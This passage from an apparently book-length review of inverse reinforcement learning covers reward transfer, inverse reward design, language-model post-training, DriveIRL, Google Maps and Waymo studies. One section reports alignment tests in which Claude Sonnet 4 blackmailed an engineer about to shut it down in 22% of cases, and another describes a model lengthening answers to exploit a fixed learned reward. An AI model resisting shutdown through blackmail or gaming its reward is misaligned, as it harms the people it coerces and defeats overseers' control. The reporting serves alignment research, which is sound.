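|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Information gain after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

With uniformly diverse lists, nearly all the improvement came from using more than one environment. Cycling through the environments cut the worst regret from 18.18 to 3.15, and choosing them by information gain cut it only slightly further, to 2.86. Each environment on such a list provides different information, so the information-gain rule chose them about equally often.

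The choice of environment mattered much more with arbitrarily diverse lists, where cycling wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. The information-gain rule mostly chose environments that transferred well to the others, plus the most isolated one, but its worst regret was still more than four times as high as with the uniformly diverse lists. The theory didn't predict the rule's advantage over cycling, because the rule's guarantee is better than cycling's only when the list has more environments than the reward has identifiable aspects, and here there were ten environments and 100 unknown reward values.

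Behaviour cloning beat inverse reinforcement learning from one environment on both kinds of list. This weakens the argument that a reward transfers better than a policy. A likely explanation is that the demonstrations leave part of the reward undetermined, and a planner in a new environment relies on that part as much as on the rest, while a cloned policy only reproduces the demonstrated behaviour. With arbitrarily diverse lists, cloning from one environment did almost as well as learning a reward by cycling through ten.

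Skipping the warm-up gave the best results in both columns, although the guarantee requires one. The theoretical warm-up length depends on the true reward, so the researchers couldn't compute it and used a third of the budget instead, which was probably too long.

### What an unsolvable maze can reveal

In a second experiment, Villin and colleagues used 100 random mazes with three goals. Without a warm-up, the information-gain rule reached the same regret with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. The rule often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal.

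Kleine Buening and colleagues wrote that unsolvable mazes "yield no information at all". Their rule tends to avoid these mazes because every policy does about equally badly when no goal is within reach, so the expected regret is close to zero.

But a soft-optimal expert in an open maze with no reachable goal chooses evenly among her actions. Her wandering shows that all the cells she can reach have the same reward. In an ordinary maze, she heads for a goal and passes most cells too quickly to reveal this. If the commuter couldn't get to the office and drove around town at random, an observer could infer that she likes all the streets equally.

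This information is only as reliable as the learner's model of the expert. A person in a maze with no way out might sit down, search for a hidden door or complain to the experimenter, and a learner whose model predicted that the person would wander evenly through the maze would misinterpret all three. In the experiments, the simulated expert was soft-optimal and the learner was given the expert's temperature. The results therefore show that unsolvable environments can be informative, but they don't show that researchers should put people in them.

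Villin and colleagues also describe a version that selects all the environments before the expert starts, using a reward of zero as the initial guess. Its guarantee is looser, but it would suit an expert who is available for only one day. Like the main method, it can choose only from the environments on the list.

### Treating a stated reward as local evidence

In situations that no one anticipated, a machine can at least take account of what it doesn't know. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to rewards that a designer writes down. The designer writes the reward with certain environments in mind, so it is evidence about what she wants there but may not be a reliable guide to what she wants elsewhere.

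Suppose the commuter writes a reward for a town without tolls, and it only subtracts one point per minute of travel. Any weight on tolls would have produced the same routes in that town, so the machine should treat every possible weight as equally consistent with what she wrote. A machine that took the reward literally would ignore tolls when choosing routes in a city that has them.

The method calculates how likely each possible reward is to be the true one, given the reward the designer wrote. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. In one approximation, the machine computes how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, treats that behaviour as expert demonstrations, and runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on them.

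It then plans for the worst case. If the toll weight could be anything from 0 to −10 and a toll road saves three minutes, the worst outcome of taking it is a net loss of seven points, so the machine stays on the free road. If the commuter minds a toll only as much as two extra minutes of travel, she loses one point per trip by avoiding the toll road.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a grid called Lavaland. The training map had only dirt, grass and the target, while the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that followed the written reward literally often drove through the lava, while the cautious robot mostly avoided it. The method worked even when the robot had no label for lava and had to rely on raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the familiar terrain types. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could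 mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because it reasoned from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which aren't a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings.

Unexpected situations pose a further problem, because the machine can be cautious only about differences that its features capture. If those features don't include water depth, a flooded street looks the same to the machine as a dry one.

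Caution also keeps the machine away from good surprises, such as what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". The machine also needs a reference point for comparing its options, because without one, adding a constant to every feature can change which option looks safest. If the reference point is staying still, the machine tends to stay still when it is very uncertain, which is sensible beside a lava field but dangerous in a town that people need to evacuate. In the researchers' tests, the average of the training features worked best as the reference point, probably because the test maps had routes similar to those in training.

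### Averaging the rewards that fit

Lazzati and Metelli's average-case method takes little computation. They proved that planning for the lowest average regret is the same as planning with the average of all the rewards under consideration, and their choice of weights gives a simple formula for that average. If the expert always takes the best action, the average reward, after rescaling, is 1 for the action she took in each state she visited and 0 for every other action there. In states that don't appear in the data, their algorithm gives every action the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions.

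At junction A, the left road therefore gets 1, and the right road and the third road both get 0. If the left road closes, the machine can't learn about the ford from the rewards for the other two. On streets the commuter never drove, the machine chooses between actions only by where they lead, and it will tend to head back to places where it can repeat what she did.

For a soft-optimal expert, the average reward is log π(a|s), which is −0.31 for the left road and −1.31 for the right. A soft-optimal machine that plans with these rewards goes left on 73% of mornings, wherever the left road leads. In any environment, this reward gives every state a value of zero, so the dynamics don't affect the machine's choices and it reproduces the expert's policy exactly, as an ideal clone would. Lazzati and Metelli's planner always takes the best action instead, but it still favours what the expert usually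 did.

In one of their simulations, the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. When the researchers reversed the controls, so that the action for "right" moved the agent left, the agent's new policy was still to repeat the expert's actions. This policy is good if she liked the actions themselves, but poor if she wanted to reach a particular place.

### Reporting how wrong the answer could be

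Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply the worst-case rule and report the largest possible error along with the answer. In their example, a simulated person, Alice, has preferences about three kinds of object on a road. The learner has to use one demonstration and five comparisons to estimate how much more she would like always steering right than always steering left.

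The difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02 across the rewards that fit the feedback. The method returns the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. The true value was 0.39. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64, with no way of knowing it. The reported error also shows that the feedback was not enough to determine which policy Alice prefers, since the range includes zero.

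Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that some problems have no robust solution, because even the best answer could be badly wrong. Researchers can then either collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. The algorithm estimates the difference between two given policies, so choosing a route through a new city would require another method.

As with other worst-case methods, the result depends on the range of rewards that the designer allows at the start, which is 0 to 1 here. Feedback that has no bearing on flooded streets can't narrow that range for them. The worst case for driving through the water then depends entirely on the designer's limits, and limits that are too narrow would make it look better than it is.

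## Where inverse reinforcement learning has been applied

Most of the examples so far come from driving and robotics, and a common claim is that most of the method's successes do too. Surveys of inverse reinforcement learning support this claim for work up to about 2021, but only by listing examples. There appears to be no published count of studies by area of application.

Arora and Doshi name nine applications in the introduction to their survey: flying a remote-controlled helicopter, steering a robot around people, sailing a boat, learning driving styles, predicting taxi routes, planning a legged robot's footsteps, anticipating pedestrians, saving energy while driving, and slipping past a security patrol. All nine involve something or someone moving through physical space. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) give four main examples of inverse reinforcement learning in *An Algorithmic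 Perspective on Imitation Learning*: driving a simulated car, planning paths, planning a robot's motions, and catching a ball in a cup. But they wrote for a robotics series, so their examples are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

Other reviews list similar applications. *Advances and applications in inverse reinforcement learning* names robotics, autonomous vehicles and the analysis of human intent. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu et al. (2025) highlight driving, robot control and sports analytics as applications of a related method, which infers the constraints an expert follows. Hassani, Hallaji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a much longer list that includes health care, education, finance and energy, but those are applications of reinforcement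 learning in general. They use a self-driving car to explain the inverse version.

The number of applications depends on what counts as inverse reinforcement learning. Arora and Doshi present helicopter flight as an early success, in which inverse reinforcement learning recovered an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features. Osa and colleagues list acrobatic helicopter flight under behaviour cloning, because the system they describe learned its flight paths by supervised learning. Economists who estimate people's rewards from their choices solve much the same problem under another name, and including their work would make the field seem less centred on robotics.

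### Why roads and robots suit the method

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a record of what the expert did in each state, which is easy to collect with vehicles and robots. A phone can log a commuter's position, motion-capture cameras can track a person's arm, and a remote-controlled robot can store every command it receives.

The dynamics are also known or fairly easy to simulate. A map shows where each turn leads, and a physics simulator predicts how a robot arm will move. This makes it more practical to do the repeated planning that many of the algorithms need.

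Experts are easy to find, at least for driving. Osa and colleagues point out that people can demonstrate a task even if they couldn't program a machine to do it. Writing the reward by hand is harder than demonstrating the task. For a car merging onto a busy freeway, Arora and Doshi's simple handwritten reward function rewards the car for matching the speed of traffic, but not for leaving a safe gap in front and behind.

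The same conditions make gaps in the demonstrations easier to fill. If a driving log contains no toll roads, for example, someone can record a drive on one. Inverse reinforcement learning has therefore succeeded largely in fields where many of the missing situations are easy to stage, so its successes are weak evidence of how well it would work in other fields.

### Patients, worms and sentences

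Medicine is one of the harder fields for inverse reinforcement learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare Applications* explains that a reward for treatment has to capture clinicians' objective, which depends partly on the clinician and may take specialist knowledge to define. This is a good reason to infer the reward from what doctors do. But hospital records may leave out what a doctor noticed at the bedside, and researchers can't give patients bad treatments to see what happens. Hao and colleagues avoided both problems in their sepsis test by using a simulator.

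Arora and Doshi note that when Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, he suggested using it to model humans and animals. In *Identification of Animal Behavioral Strategies by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018) later used the tracks of roundworms on a surface with a temperature gradient to infer what temperatures the worms sought.

Neu and Szepesvári (2009), in *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to grammar. They treated working out a sentence's structure as a series of actions, and their demonstrations were sentences that people had already analysed. Tran and colleagues applied the method to recommendation, though their experiment used simulated users.

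*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to tasks on Android phones, as well as to simulated robots and a grid world. Its method uses a language model to write the reward function as code, based on expert demonstrations. A person can read the code to check whether it mentions a particular situation, which is much harder when the reward function is a neural network.

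### Writing as a series of decisions

Language models are the largest recent exception. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, describe this as a Markov decision process, and its parts correspond closely to those of the commuter's drive:

| | Commuter | Language model |
|---|---|---|
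| Starting state | Home | The prompt |
| Later states | Junctions | The prompt plus the text written so far |
| Action | Taking a road | Adding a token |
| Dynamics | Where each road leads, sometimes by chance | The token joins the end of the text, with certainty |
| Demonstration | The log of one drive | A prompt and an expert's answer |

If the text so far is "The color of the sky" and the model chooses "is", the next state is always "The color of the sky is". Because these dynamics cannot change, a reward that credits the wrong word in a sentence still ranks complete answers correctly, whereas in the two-road example, a reward that credited the wrong part of the route failed when the left road's destination changed.

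Prompts missing from the demonstrations remain a problem, and in one respect the problem is worse for text than for driving. Commuters who start from different houses often pass through the same junctions, so one driver's log can be informative about another's route. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, so answers to different prompts never share a state. The demonstrations therefore include none of the states that follow a new prompt. Collecting more demonstrations can't fix this, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. A learned reward can work on a new prompt only if it depends on features that the old and new answers share, such as politeness or correct arithmetic.

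The prompts that lack demonstrations may also differ systematically from the rest. Sun and van der Schaar asked GPT-4 to write demonstrations for prompts about being helpful and prompts about avoiding harm. They obtained answers for 42,700 of the 43,800 helpfulness prompts, but only 25,600 of the 42,500 harmlessness prompts, because of GPT-4's content filter. The filter presumably blocked many of the most dangerous requests, where a reward for harmlessness matters most.

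A language model's choice of token fully determines what it will read next only when the model is writing alone. In a conversation, the next message comes from a person, and when the model uses software tools, the results come from outside the model. In both cases, the difficulties with changed dynamics can return.

### Rewards learned from written answers

The usual way to train a language model on demonstrations is *supervised fine-tuning*, which adjusts the model to make the expert's tokens more probable. Sun and van der Schaar point out that this is behaviour cloning. To learn a reward instead, they train a classifier to tell a better set of answers from a worse one, and use its log-odds as the reward. If the classifier gives an answer a 90% chance of being from the better set, the reward is about 2.2. If it gives a 50% chance, the reward is 0.

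Sun and van der Schaar compared answers from the same model before and after fine-tuning. If they had compared GPT-4's answers with those of the untrained model, which differ more in style, the classifier might have rewarded phrases typical of GPT-4 instead of helpfulness. They then generated several answers to each test prompt and used the reward to pick one. On the helpfulness prompts, the chosen answers beat those of the fine-tuned model 93% of the time and lost 3% of the time. GPT-4 both provided the demonstrations and judged the answers, so its judgements may have been biased towards answers that resembled its own. The test prompts came from the same data set as the training prompts.

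Interest in this approach has grown because people can recognise many good answers that no computer program can check. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that only a limited set of tasks has clear, verifiable answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes using only experts' questions and answers to train a model to reason, while a critic learns to tell the model's answers from the experts'.

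Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, tested a similar idea on tasks where they could check the answers but hid the checks from the learner. A judge, itself a language model, estimated the probability that an answer came from the reference set, and this probability was the reward. These are the success rates on new questions, using the best judge for each task:

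| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward from an exact checker | Reward learned from reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| Reaching a target number, in code | 44.9% | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Working out chemical formulas | 94.5% | 67.9% | 81.6% |

The reference answers didn't show intermediate steps. Training the model to copy them barely helped with multiplication, while the learned reward let the model develop its own reasoning. This is strong evidence that a reward learned from answers can capture correctness, but the new questions were of the same kind as the old ones, so the result doesn't show whether the reward would work on different kinds of prompts.

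The researchers then trained a model to write abstracts for medical research grants from their titles. When people who had or were studying for biomedical PhDs saw a real abstract beside a generated one, they mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time. But the model received no research results, so it invented any preliminary findings in its abstracts. The judge could learn from the reference abstracts what a convincing finding looks like, but could not use them to check whether one was true.

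### When answers drift from the demonstrations

A learned reward can also fail on familiar prompts if training pushes the answers away from the demonstrations. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) used a simple reward with eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. GPT-5.1, rather than people, wrote the demonstrations for their main experiment.

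In one run, they fitted the reward once and kept it fixed. At the time of fitting, longer answers looked more like the demonstrations, so the model learned to write longer ones. Its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the model's answers usually received a higher reward than the demonstrations. This resembles the reward extrapolation error that Yue and colleagues designed CLARE to prevent.

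Refitting the reward as the model changed kept answers near 648 tokens and improved their quality. Another language model preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model in 86% of decided comparisons, against 58% with the fixed reward and 79% after fine-tuning alone. Bou and colleagues saw a similar result in a separate test on research abstracts. When they used a fixed judge, 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters.

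Refitting helps during training because demonstrations are available for comparison, but it can't correct the model's answers to a later prompt that is unlike anything in the data. Wiliński and colleagues also tried a second data set, but they used new demonstrations, so the test shows that the procedure works on other data, not that a learned reward transfers.

### Testing a reward on different subjects

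Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) tested transfer more directly in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They learned a reward from worked solutions to each of three sets of questions: school arithmetic, medicine, and a broad mix of mostly scientific subjects. They then tried each reward on all three sets, using it to choose among 16 solutions a model had written for each question.

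With two kinds of reward model, there were 18 pairings of a reward with a question set. In 12 of them, the reward had been learned from a different set of questions. All 18 gave higher accuracy than a random choice. One reward learned from medical solutions raised accuracy on arithmetic by 13 points, as much as the corresponding reward learned from arithmetic. The rewards evidently reflected something about sound reasoning that wasn't specific to a subject.

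This is encouraging, but the test was an easy one. Picking from 16 existing solutions gives a model little opportunity to exploit errors in the reward, unlike the training that produced 1,480-token answers. The rewards were also learned from more information than demonstrations usually provide. Fanconi and colleagues treated the model's own solutions as good examples if their final answers matched the expert's, and added expert solutions with deliberate errors as bad ones, so that the classifier wouldn't simply recognise the expert's style. They didn't test open-ended tasks, which often have no final answer to match.

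### Narrow examples and broader reasons

Some of the best evidence about prompts unlike the training examples comes from work that is not inverse reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude models on written examples and documents, without inferring a reward from them, and compared how far different kinds of example carried over to new situations.

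They started from tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over three such tests. The researchers then trained copies of it on different data:

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
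| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on cases like the test improved the test score but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The advice examples were much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave its opinion. Training on them raised the test score just as much with about 1/28 of the text, and the resulting model also did best overall on a broader audit.

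The advice examples were also demonstrations, so this result doesn't show explanations succeeding where demonstrations failed. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that revision the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so the advice format wasn't enough by itself. The reasons in the answers seem to have mattered at least as much as the change of situation.

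Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on habits from its earlier training when safety examples don't cover a situation. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, while the test dilemmas required it to act through software tools. In one test, the model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, which fits this explanation. Adding tools to the chat-based training also helped, even though the model never needed them.

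In related work, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different values, then fine-tuned both on the same examples of good behaviour. The two models adopted different values. Like the commuter's log, which fits two reward functions, the examples were consistent with more than one set of values, and the earlier training determined which set each model learned.

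### How far the claim holds in 2026

Older surveys of inverse reinforcement learning mostly cover robotics and driving, but much of the current research applies it to other areas. Some of this newer work adapts methods developed for robots. For example, in *Aligning Human and AI Systems*, Zeng (2025) tests algorithms on simulated robots and then adapts them to train language models.

The claim is more accurate for systems in regular use. The language-model results above come from research experiments, while the method's best-documented uses outside the laboratory are in transport, including route planning in Google Maps and the DriveIRL driving system. Success in transport may not indicate that the method can learn human values.

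*Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning implicitly learns a reward for every token, and shows how to extract it from the fine-tuned model. If the definition of inverse reinforcement learning included all fine-tuning on demonstrations, chatbots would probably be its most widespread application. But most chatbots never use this implicit reward to select their output, so their success wouldn't be evidence that a learned reward can be trusted in situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

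## What driving, routing and robot systems show

Motional, a self-driving car company, tested a planner called DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) describe it as the first learning-based planner to drive a car in dense city traffic using inverse reinforcement learning.

DriveIRL's demonstrations covered a narrow range of driving. They consisted of 182,032 scenarios of 11 seconds each, or about 556 hours, recorded in central Las Vegas. The car drove straight in 89.6% of them and never moved in 29.4%. It followed another vehicle with a gap of less than 1.7 seconds in only 6.2%. The researchers filtered out lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn to follow traffic within a lane.

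The recordings are part of a larger dataset called nuPlan. It excludes night driving and heavy rain, which would make its automatic labels less reliable (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*).

### What the engineers built by hand

DriveIRL chooses a path in three steps:

1. A hand-written generator proposes 50 to 150 paths along the planned route. Each has a constant acceleration, from hard braking to moderate speeding up, and leads back to the lane if the car has drifted.
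2. A hand-written safety filter removes paths that could end in a collision. It assumes that the car follows the path for one second and then brakes firmly, while every other vehicle brakes hard. The gap to the vehicle ahead must never fall below 1.5 metres.
3. A neural network gives each remaining path a reward, and the car follows the path with the highest one.

Only the third step uses inverse reinforcement learning. The network learns from the maximum-entropy formula, but the sum in the denominator covers the proposed paths instead of every possible route. These paths differ mainly in speed, so the learned reward mostly determines how fast the car goes. If a tree fell across the lane, the car could stop but not drive around it, however good its reward was, because the generator proposes no such path.

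The engineers' idea of safety also affected what counted as a demonstration. The expert's exact path was not among the proposals, so the researchers used the closest proposal as the demonstration. Sometimes that proposal was unsafe even though the expert's path was safe. When the researchers didn't remove unsafe proposals first, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.1% to 3.6%.

### Getting more from the same recordings

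Phan-Minh and colleagues made up for gaps in the data in two ways. One was to add noise during training by randomly shifting the car's starting position, typically by about a metre along the lane and slightly less sideways, and making small changes to its heading and speed. The network therefore had to choose good paths from positions slightly off the expert's line.

This raised the average safety score, which combines collisions, leaving the road, near-collisions and tailgating, from 0.850 to 0.925, on a scale where the expert scores 1. Removing the noise lowered the score more than removing any single feature from the reward did. Noise had this large an effect even though the researchers expected it to matter less for DriveIRL than for behaviour cloning, where errors compound, because DriveIRL's generator already steers the car back to its lane.

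The other technique was *focal loss*, which gives more weight to scenarios that the network predicts badly. If P is the probability that the network gives to the demonstrated path, the usual penalty is −log P. Focal loss multiplies this by (1 − P)². The multiplier is 0.01 for a routine scenario with P = 0.9 and 0.81 for a badly predicted one with P = 0.1. The network tends to predict rare scenarios badly, so focal loss gives them more influence on training.

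Focal loss raised the safety score from 0.910 to 0.925. It also reduced the average error relative to the expert's path from 5.8 to 4.5 in right turns and from 5.1 to 4.2 in left turns. These errors were still about twice the 2.2 for driving straight. Duplicating the rare scenarios raised the safety score almost as much, to 0.922.

Neither technique could teach the car to drive in heavy rain, because noise covers only positions a metre or two from the recorded ones and focal loss can't increase the weight of a scenario that isn't in the data.

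### Two short road tests

On the Strip, DriveIRL handled heavy traffic, drivers cutting in and busy hotel entrances. It drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the safety filter and 6.9 of 8.5 miles with it. A human operator was there to take over in situations the system wasn't designed for, including construction zones, bus stops and making way for emergency vehicles. The tests therefore left out many of the unusual situations where a learned reward is most likely to fail.

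The operator also took over twice for undesired behaviour in 8.8 miles without the filter, and never for that reason in 6.9 miles with it. This is weak evidence that the filter helped, because at the unfiltered rate there would be a 21% chance of seeing no such takeovers in 6.9 miles. The evidence from simulation is stronger. Over 3,000 test scenarios, the filter cut the collision rate from 0.3% to 0.1% and tailgating from 1.7% to 0.6%.

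An earlier system divided the work similarly. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) used inverse reinforcement learning to tune a Volkswagen planner, while fixed constraints kept its choices safe. They recorded only static scenes, with object recognition switched off, and learned separate rewards for straight and curvy roads. Learning from random initial weights brought the planner's path 73% closer to a human driver's on straight roads and 43% closer on curves. The improvements were only 22% and 4% when learning started from an engineer's hand-tuned weights. The method saved a lot of tedious tuning, but these tests don't show whether its rewards would work around other traffic.

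### A reward for the world's roads

Google Maps has used inverse reinforcement learning on a far larger scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a road network with 200 million states, where each state is a stretch of road and each action is a turn. The researchers trained the system on about 110 million trips.

The researchers counted a route as accurate only if it matched the driver's route exactly. Accuracy for cars rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative improvement of 15.9% over a planner that used travel times and hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For two-wheelers such as mopeds, which they tested in fewer cities, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative improvement of 24.1%.

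This is a success for transfer, though a limited one. A network of 200 million road segments has about 40 quadrillion pairs of starting points and destinations, so the training trips can include at most about one pair in 360 million. The system can plan routes for the other pairs because a road keeps the same learned reward wherever the driver is going, whereas a policy would need separate instructions for each destination. Most of the trips the system plans are new, but they usually consist of roads that other people have driven.

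The demonstrations came only from people using the app's navigation mode. A commuter who knows her way to work probably leaves navigation off, so the data would miss her usual shortcut. Some of the drivers were presumably following the app's directions, so their routes would partly reflect earlier versions of the planner. The researchers also removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length. They trained and tested on different dates within the same two weeks, so the gains in accuracy apply to similar trips on the same roads.

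### Roads that few people drive

The researchers compared rewards based on a road's features, such as its type, surface and speed limit, with rewards that give every road its own number. They tested them in nine cities, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham. These are the shares of routes that matched exactly:

| Reward | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
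| Weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network using features | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One number per road | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus one number per road | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Giving each road its own number in the reward helped most because that number can capture facts the features miss. In Nottingham, the map marked a useful road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The features scored the road poorly, but drivers kept using it, and the road's own number corrected the error. If someone started closing the gate, that number would be wrong.

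Each road's own number starts at zero, and training pushes it back towards zero unless the trips provide enough evidence to move it. The number therefore has little effect on roads that drivers rarely have reason to consider. On those roads, the combined model relies on the neural network, which can apply what it learned about similar roads elsewhere, while the model with only per-road numbers relies on travel times and the hand-tuned penalties.

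The combined model should therefore work better on quiet roads, but the table is weak evidence that it does, because accuracy is averaged over trips and most trips use busy roads. The data contain an average of roughly 30 visits for each per-road number, and many quiet roads must have far fewer.

Even feature-based rewards didn't transfer fully between regions. The system learns a separate reward for each region, and accuracy fell when the researchers used one region's reward in another. People may have different preferences in different regions, or the same feature may mean different things. An unpaved road, for example, could be pleasant in one country and impassable in another. The reward could also be partly arbitrary, since many rewards fit the same trips. The drop in accuracy isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

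### Dangers that good drivers avoid

Skilled drivers rarely get into danger, so their demonstrations contain little evidence about how to get out of it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) illustrates this with a driver learning a new circuit. While she learns, an observer sees her in many situations, including dangerous ones, and can work out which to avoid. Once she is an expert, she may visit only a small part of the possible states.

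Their remedy is to learn from how a beginner improves. Suppose the commuter's third road does lead through a ford. In her first week in town she takes it one morning in five, and by her third week she almost never does. A log that starts a year later contains no trips through the ford, but the early log includes her trying it and giving it up.

The method describes her policy by a set of adjustable numbers and measures how they change from one period to the next. It then looks for the feature weights ω that make the following sum as small as possible:

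Σ ‖Δₜ − αₜ Gₜ ω‖²

Δₜ is the change in her policy after period t, and αₜ is her learning rate. Gₜ describes how small policy changes would alter her totals for each feature, such as minutes, tolls and water. The method therefore assumes that she always changes her behaviour in the direction that improves her total reward fastest. Ramponi and colleagues tested it only in simulations. Real beginners also change their routes out of habit or on a friend's advice, and collecting their mistakes on public roads would be dangerous.

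Expert data can still teach a learner about danger. A good driver keeps her distance, and a learner can compare this with the closer following she could have chosen. DriveIRL's generator provides such comparisons by proposing paths that would bring the car too close to the one ahead. Each path's features include the time until a collision, and removing this feature raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 5.5%. With it, DriveIRL learned from careful driving alone that getting too close is bad.

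Getting out of danger is harder to learn from expert demonstrations than avoiding it. If a car is already skidding, all the available actions may look bad, and the machine has to rank them. An expert who slows down well before the ice never shows how she would rank those actions.

### How people want to be driven

Even a complete record of someone's driving may not show how they want a machine to drive them. For *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), Basu, Yang and colleagues recorded 15 students driving in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode as passengers with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. They didn't know that one was theirs.

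On average, the 15 participants preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. Nine of them preferred a different style from their own on at least one of the four tasks. Participants usually believed they were choosing their own style, but 46% to 67% failed to identify it, depending on the task. The style they preferred correlated strongly with the one they thought was theirs (0.86), which correlated much less with their actual style (0.40).

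The preference varied by task. The difference was significant on only two of the four, and on one the students on average chose a more aggressive style than their own. The study was also small, and its simulator didn't move, which may have affected how fast the car seemed to be going. Still, the study identifies a gap that more driving data can't fill, because every demonstration shows what a person does as a driver, and she will be a passenger when the machine drives.

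Asking people to compare examples could help. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) proposes learning rewards from people's comparisons of robot behaviours, partly because demonstrations are often poor when a robot is hard to control. A passenger could compare two recordings of a near miss without driving through one. Each comparison gives only a little information, so Bıyık also developed ways to choose the most informative questions.

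### Waymo's hardest scenarios

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) at the self-driving car company Waymo tested whether imitation became less reliable in difficult situations. They split over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second segments and ranked the segments by how likely an existing planner was to have a collision or near miss in them. They used this ranking as a stand-in for rarity, which they couldn't measure directly.

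They compared behaviour cloning with adversarial imitation, which trains a policy against a classifier much as AIRL does. They also tested ordinary reinforcement learning with a simple handwritten reward, which penalised getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road. Their own method combined cloning with that reward. These are the percentages of simulated segments in which the car hit something or left the road:

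| Method | Trained on all data: all scenarios | Trained on all data: hardest 1% | Trained on hardest 10%: all scenarios | Trained on hardest 10%: hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 4.4% | 9.7% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial imitation | 2.5% | 7.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Handwritten reward only | 6.7% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| Cloning plus handwritten reward | 3.4% | 3.7% | 2.8% | 2.6% |

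Both imitation methods failed more often in the hardest scenarios, while the combined method barely got worse. After training on the hardest 10% of segments, the combined method had 38% fewer failures in the hardest scenarios than adversarial imitation. The designers already knew that collisions were bad, so they could tell the machine this without demonstrations of collisions. This approach works for dangers that people can describe in advance.

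The choice of training data also made a large difference. Cloning did better, even across all scenarios, after training on only the hardest 10%, which had 400,000 segments, about a sixteenth as many as the full training set. But when Lu and colleagues trained the clone on only the hardest 1%, its failure rate across all scenarios rose to 6.9%.

The combined method's advantage is smaller than the failure rates suggest. After training on the hardest segments, it covered only 88% of the distance the human driver did, compared with 98% for cloning, so some of its safety may have come from driving less far. Across all scenarios, it also failed slightly more often than adversarial imitation. The other vehicles in the simulation replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. In a sample of 40 of the combined method's failures, 15 were collisions in which another vehicle hit the car because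 the car had departed from the recording.

The study also didn't take a reward inferred by inverse reinforcement learning and test it in a new environment. Adversarial imitation is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, but Lu and colleagues evaluated the policy trained alongside the classifier.

### Taking a planner to another city

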